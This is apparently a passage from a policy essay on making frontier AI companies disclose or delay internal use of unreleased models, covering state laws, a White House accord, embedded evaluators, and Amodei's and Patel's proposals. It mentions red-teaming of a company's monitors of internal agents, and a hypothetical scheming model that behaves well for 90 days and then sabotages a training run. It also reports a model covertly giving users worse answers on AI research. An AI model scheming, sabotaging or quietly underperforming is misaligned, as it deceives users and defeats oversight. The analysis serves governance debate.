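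| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors models, and how it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Could help an attacker, or the model itself, avoid the monitoring | Redact the public version |
| Governance | Who has access, and which uses the company forbids | Embarrassment | Let outsiders review the rules in confidence |

These remedies do more to protect trade secrets than to spare companies embarrassment. A company can hide a technical detail and still give a useful account of its safeguards, but if humans review almost none of the changes to its training code, any honest summary will look bad. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the disclosures may alarm regulators. They also note that a company that has to publish bad findings may stop looking for them, and that a company with weak rules may excuse them by pointing to a competitor whose rules are weaker.

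Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The reports would cover any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the model is also on sale. Including released models makes sense for preventing accidents, because they can also sabotage a training run. But unreleased models are the ones that matter for the balance of power, because everyone else can at least buy and study the released ones.

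Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research recommend that a company test a model for scheming before staff use it, and write a system card at that point for selected employees and government agencies. They also propose rules on who may use the most advanced systems, a team and a board to oversee internal use, and emergency plans drawn up with governments. They address these recommendations to companies and suggest that a developer could get help with energy and security in return for being open with the government. That might persuade companies faster than a $1 million fine, but it would also tie developers and the state more closely together.

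### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" here is just the president's preferred name for AI.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it reaches models before release. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

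1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including hacking, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

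These are reasonable controls against accidents, and an independent committee could restrain a reckless chief executive. But the information goes to the company's own board. The accord creates no new legal duties, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they may learn more about one another's practices than the public does.

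### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see what its staff see instead of waiting for a report. In autumn 2026, Amodei proposed that every developer bring in evaluators with "employee-like access". Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei regards the accord as support for similar steps across the industry. That is a generous reading, because an auditor who visits to check controls may see much less than someone with an employee's access.

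Such access has already revealed problems that Anthropic couldn't have disclosed in a written report because it didn't know about them. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

In May 2026, METR published a report for which four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) had let it use the strongest models they had internally. It was the first assessment of the risks of internal use to cover several companies. The balance-of-power argument requires someone independent who has seen the most capable models of all the main rivals, and METR came close to filling that role. However, it was studying the danger from the models and did not assess which company was ahead.

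Embedded evaluators need the company's invitation, and they can publish only what it allows, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. A law could require companies to give evaluators access. It could also let evaluators send their full findings to a regulator, even if the public gets a shorter version.

### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires developers to disclose internal models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, came closest on paper. Under the bill, the Department of Energy could request a developer's code, training data and model parameters, and a developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model. But as Kwon and Casper note, the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company that never planned to release a model would lose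 nothing from the ban, and the department wouldn't know to ask about that model unless somebody told it.

Congress took more interest in September 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another group of senators was drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that the senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election. Senator Mark Warner then tried to pass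 a separate AI safety bill in the Senate, but a Republican objection stopped it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

As of the end of November, Amodei had offered only an early outline of possible legislation. It includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of development.

A federal law could also leave officials knowing less. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. If it replaced SB 53 and RAISE without requiring developers to report on internal use, the quarterly summaries would end, and a power to block releases wouldn't replace the information in them.

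### Whether disclosure would change the balance

Disclosing an unreleased model doesn't give its capabilities to people without access. Like the NSA's warning about cryptography, disclosure helps most when people can prepare without the model. Suppose a hospital needs six months to replace a vulnerable system, and a developer releases a model three months after its own staff start using it. If the developer discloses the model when staff start using it, the hospital can be halfway through the replacement when the public gets the model, instead of just starting.

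Disclosure also makes other remedies possible. A security agency can't ask for early access to a model it doesn't know about, and a court can't order a company to stop using one. Rival companies are in a better position than either because they may already have a comparable model. Disclosure mainly gives them a reason to look for signs of misuse, which is the part of the balance-of-power argument that depends most on rivals knowing what other companies are doing.

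News of a rival's progress could also make a race worse, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests. Charnock and colleagues worry especially about figures showing that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, since competitors may feel they have to do the same. This is a good reason to keep exact figures confidential but a weaker reason to hide a model's existence, because developers already announce unreleased models when it suits them, as OpenAI did with the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Competitors therefore already get the alarming news, but not the information about safeguards that might calm them.

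Reports can leak too. A file on every leading developer's internal models would attract foreign spies, and a state emergency office is probably easier to break into than an intelligence agency. California has exempted the summaries from its public records law, but that doesn't protect them from theft. Kwon and Casper answer that banking, nuclear power and medicine have found ways to give regulators confidential information. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site. The safest approach is probably to leave the most sensitive material at the company and let inspectors read it there, so the report contains little worth stealing.

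Confidential reports inform officials but not the public. If the danger is that a government and a company will act together, a confidential report to that government may increase it. State laws help somewhat, because state officials in California and New York don't answer to the president, and California can share what it learns with its legislature. But citizens, foreign hospitals and small security companies still learn nothing from a summary that stays in a state office.

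Neither California nor New York has a way to check that a summary is accurate. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later hold their published frameworks against them. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This may not be enough. Outsiders would not have learned that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report was too definite if METR had not seen the private one.

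### A minimum useful disclosure

For companies that find the full list too demanding, Charnock and colleagues select four disclosures that they think bring large benefits at little cost:

- which worrying behaviors the company watches for, and how it plans to respond;
- broadly, how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- what safety measures apply to internal models;
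- what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

Three of these are about whether a model might do something its developer doesn't want. Only the comparison with public models helps outsiders judge what the developer could do to them with the model. Outsiders would also need to know when staff began using the model to measure the release gap, and roughly how many people have access to the full version to judge the risk that a few of them will misuse it. Charnock and colleagues include the number of people with access in their longer list, but not among the four.

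A public notice of a few sentences could give the date, the areas where the model is much stronger and the number of people with access. For Mythos, Anthropic might have announced in early March that most of its staff were using a model far better than Opus 4.6 at turning software flaws into working attacks. Criminals couldn't have used that sentence to build anything, and security teams would have had about five more weeks to prepare. The developer could give regulators the supporting evidence in confidence, and an embedded evaluator could confirm that the notice was accurate and left out nothing important.

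The notice would need to be due soon after first use, perhaps within two weeks, because a quarterly schedule can take up most of the warning time. Deciding what counts as first use is harder. METR dates Anthropic's models by when most employees could use them, which is easy to establish. But a rule based on that date would never apply to a model that an executive shared with only ten people, the case Davidson and colleagues fear most. A second trigger, such as the amount of computing power a model uses, would cover some of these models. For the rest, the public would depend on an evaluator with enough access to notice the model, or on one of the ten people reporting it.

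## Proposals to tie internal use to public release

A law meant to narrow the gap would have to change what companies do with their newest models, because telling a hospital how far behind it is does not help it catch up. Two proposals, published on November 30 and December 2, 2026, would make such a change by limiting when a company may use a new model for AI research.

### Amodei's waiting period

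Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period each time a company trains a significantly more capable frontier model. During that period, the company could not use the model to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

The proposal aims to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement. Companies have used AI for years in mundane parts of their research, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without human help or understanding, and the successor could then do the same. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should let it happen. There are many stages between the two extremes, so the proposal limits the speed of the process. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*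 (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison of the proposal to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, not a permanent commitment, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. It also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

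A waiting period doesn't give anyone outside the company access to the model. It could narrow the release gap indirectly, by slowing progress or by giving the company time to prepare a release before its researchers need the model. But Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Together, these steps could widen the gap, because its researchers wait 14 days for a new model while its customers wait until the filters are ready.

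### How much time the delays buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what the delays would achieve. Gould and Bostock made their own estimates with the project's latest model of how AI speeds up AI research. The table gives the expected delay to three milestones:

| Wait after each new model | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
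|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

By contrast, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during those six weeks, so the delayed model can presumably use whatever the researchers discover.

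The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each successive model. But Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9% in two weeks and about 46% in 60 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each would add up to a delay of 84 days. Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate and criticizes Amodei for not adopting the longer wait unless competitors do too.

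All the figures in the table come from versions of one forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, none of the estimates is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoped would greatly reduce the risk.

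Anthropic could still make good use of a short delay. It is using the six weeks to protect its models' parameters from theft and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards. A forecast of when capabilities will arrive doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be.

### Patel's amendment

Patel supports the waiting period but would amend it so that no AI company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

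Patel thinks that before releasing a model, companies should take time to make it honest and helpful and to build safeguards against its use for weapons and cyberattacks. Patel also thinks it might be sensible for the public version to refuse to help with frontier AI research. Otherwise, foreign competitors could use it to build their next model while American companies were still waiting. Under Patel's proposal, for example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, was also available to the public.

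The history of those models shows how different the rules are. Suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in late February 2026, when most of its staff got an early version, and that Fable 5 counts as its public release:

| Rule | First day Anthropic could use Mythos to build a successor |
|---|---|
| None | Late February |
| 14-day wait | Mid-March |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Late April to late May |
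| 90 days after public release | September 7, or September 26 if the 19 days of Fable's suspension don't count |

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, so Patel's rule would have kept the first Mythos out of this research until a later version was on the market. In practice, the rule would have given the company a strong reason to release Fable sooner.

Patel thinks a rule is necessary because companies will otherwise have less and less reason to release their best models. Preparing a public product takes staff away from research, and Patel also expects new releases to become unpopular. In a year or two, AI may begin to do some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If each new model then threatens another group of workers, a company could avoid much of the public anger by using the model only for its own research.

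Customers may also matter less to these companies than they used to. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, a response on the forum LessWrong, AdamYedidia (2026) quotes Patel's figures from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and an estimated 70% or more of its computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. Patel concludes that these companies are built around recursive self-improvement and "happen to be serving users on the way."

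If the figures are right, Anthropic gives research priority in allocating its chips, but it may still need customers. The other 30% or so of its computing power presumably brings in most of its revenue, and investors may be less willing to pay for research if sales fall. Patel's forecast is most convincing for a company that expects to reach superintelligence soon and has already raised enough money to get there.

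### What release would do for the balance of power

Patel also hopes the rule will alert the public and governments, make companies race less, and prevent "some crazy concentration of power" inside the leading company. It would do this by stopping a company from secretly using one model to build a second and the second to build a third. The public would have at least three months with each model before that model could help build another. A company could still build several hidden models, but only with the help of models that other people had too.

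The rule covers only the use of a model to build its successor. An executive could keep a new model private and use it for hacking, propaganda or planning a coup. The company would lose the model's help with research while it stayed private, but someone about to seize power might accept that.

A stricter proposal would close this loophole. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests banning every internal use except safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. An auditor could let the company use a model early to deal with a specific emergency. This version protects outsiders better during the wait, but it doesn't require a release, so an executive could use the model secretly afterward.

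Patel would allow the public version of a model to refuse AI research, which also weakens the rule as a check on power. After 90 days, the company could still use an unrestricted version to build its next model, while everyone else's version refused to help with such work. The public would have caught up in many tasks but not in AI research, where each advance can speed up the next. That gap could be worth accepting to slow foreign competitors, but only companies with strong models of their own could keep up with the leader in research.

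Anthropic has already imposed a similar restriction. At first, it deliberately gave Fable 5 users worse answers about frontier AI development without telling them. After developers protested in June, the company apologized but kept the restriction, saying it would openly send such requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to *Why Anthropic Freaked Out the AI Industry This Week* (2026).

### When a model is safe enough to build another

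Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is far too dangerous to use for building its successor. Patel compares this use to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and then leaving it at home with a baby. Patel claims that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting a model to build its successor.

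This isn't quite true, because misuse by a customer and misconduct by a model are different problems. A model that does whatever its user asks may be very safe with honest researchers, but if millions of strangers can use it, one of them will eventually be a terrorist. If its filters stop 99.99% of dangerous requests and people make 100,000 of them, about ten get through. This risk is much smaller when the only users are a company's few thousand vetted employees. A scheming model might instead be more dangerous inside the company, helping customers faithfully for 90 days and then sabotaging the next training run.

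Patel's argument is stronger when a company holds a model back because it can't trust the model itself, one of the worries Mills's sources described. A company that can't rely on its monitors should keep the model out of AI research as well as off the market.

AdamYedidia wrote that Patel's essay had substantially changed their mind about releasing very powerful models, but they were less convinced that a trouble-free release would prove a model safe for research. This doubt seems justified, because customers don't normally give a model control over training its successor. If the public version refuses such work, the release won't test how the model behaves when doing it. A release would still expose some faults that the developer's own tests had missed, because customers use models in so many ways.

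### Defining a release and checking compliance

A law would have to specify how closely the public version must resemble the internal one. Safeguards alone can make the two behave very differently, as Hugging Face found when Fable refused to help investigate the break-in. Without a clear standard, a company could meet its obligation by releasing a version too restricted to be of much use. The law could require both versions to use the same underlying model and let regulators approve each restriction.

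The price and usage limits of a public release also matter. In *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) describes an Anthropic research run in which an unreleased model wrote 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in 36 hours. A $200 monthly subscription allows about 3 million in the same time. At the highest list price for public models, the whole run would cost about $1,250, which many businesses and universities could afford. Releasing the model through an ordinary pay-per-use service would therefore close much of this particular gap, but releasing it only through subscriptions would not.

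Anyone can check the date of a public release, which gives Patel's rule an advantage over a wait that begins when training ends. Proving that a company didn't use a model for something is much harder. Annawang proposes that the developer start the wait by sending an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters. The hash identifies the model without revealing it, but somebody still has to inspect the company's computers to see what each model is being used for. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any such commitment.

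Even an evaluator with full access would have to make difficult judgments. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, but a better method for catching a model's mistakes could also make the next model more capable. To stop companies from avoiding the rule by advancing in small steps, annawang would compare each version with the last model that had completed its waiting period.

### Attackers and foreign competitors

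Public release gives criminals access to the model too. Patel would give companies time to build safeguards, but under the rule, a company whose filters weren't ready could not use its newest model to build the next one. It would therefore have a reason to invest in better filters or to release the model with poor ones. Amodei's outline would let the government block unsafe releases, which would discourage the second choice. Together, the two rules would also let officials slow a company's research by delaying its releases, a power they could abuse.

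Competition with China is the more difficult problem. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If a 60- to 90-day wait set them back 3.5 to 5 months, they would lose about 30% to 80% of that lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese progress, which partly depends on American models, also slowed. Patel's rule could set American companies back further because its countdown starts later, and it would also guarantee Chinese companies new models to distill. A ban on AI research wouldn't prevent distillation, which can use answers to ordinary questions.

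Lifland doubts that any domestic rule can make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei also wants international coordination, but he thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

### Keeping the model and selling the results

Some insiders favor nearly the opposite of Patel's rule. Mills describes a proposal to keep frontier models inside the leading companies and give customers access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* had argued in July 2026 that companies might do this because products built with their best models could be worth more to them than selling access to the models.

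Selling a model's results would be safer in some ways than releasing the model. A hospital could buy a repaired program or a new drug without criminals getting access to the model that made it. Competitors would also have fewer of the model's answers to distill. If filters against misuse keep failing, selling results may be the only way for the public to benefit from the strongest models without large risks.

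However, selling a model's work without releasing the model would not help the balance of power, because it would make the release gap permanent. The seller would decide which problems its model worked on, and could refuse to help a competitor or a critic. A court could buy a legal analysis but could not use the model to investigate the seller. The company would also keep using the model for its own research, so the danger that most concerns Patel would remain. Lawmakers who adopted Patel's rule would have to say whether selling a product built with a model counts as releasing the model. If it did, the rule would do little to narrow the gap.

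Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has defended a plan in which secrecy is temporary. As Buterin summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the companies that care most about alignment would extend their lead, pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous, and work on making one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful competitors caught up.

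Buterin objects that every group believes it is the good one. Alexander once argued that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks racing ahead fails this test. A hidden lead is just as useful to a reckless company as to a careful one, and outsiders can't easily tell which kind of company has it. Alexander's plan may still be the better choice if careless competitors are certain to keep racing, but everyone else would have to trust the leader when they have the least power to resist it.

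Kokotajlo proposes that companies share their methods without releasing their models. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, they would be open about "everything but the model weights" (the parameters) so that outsiders could check their work. Because this would help other developers catch up, including foreign ones, the AI Futures Project combines it with an international slowdown that each side can verify. A hospital that cannot train a model would still have to wait for someone to sell it one.
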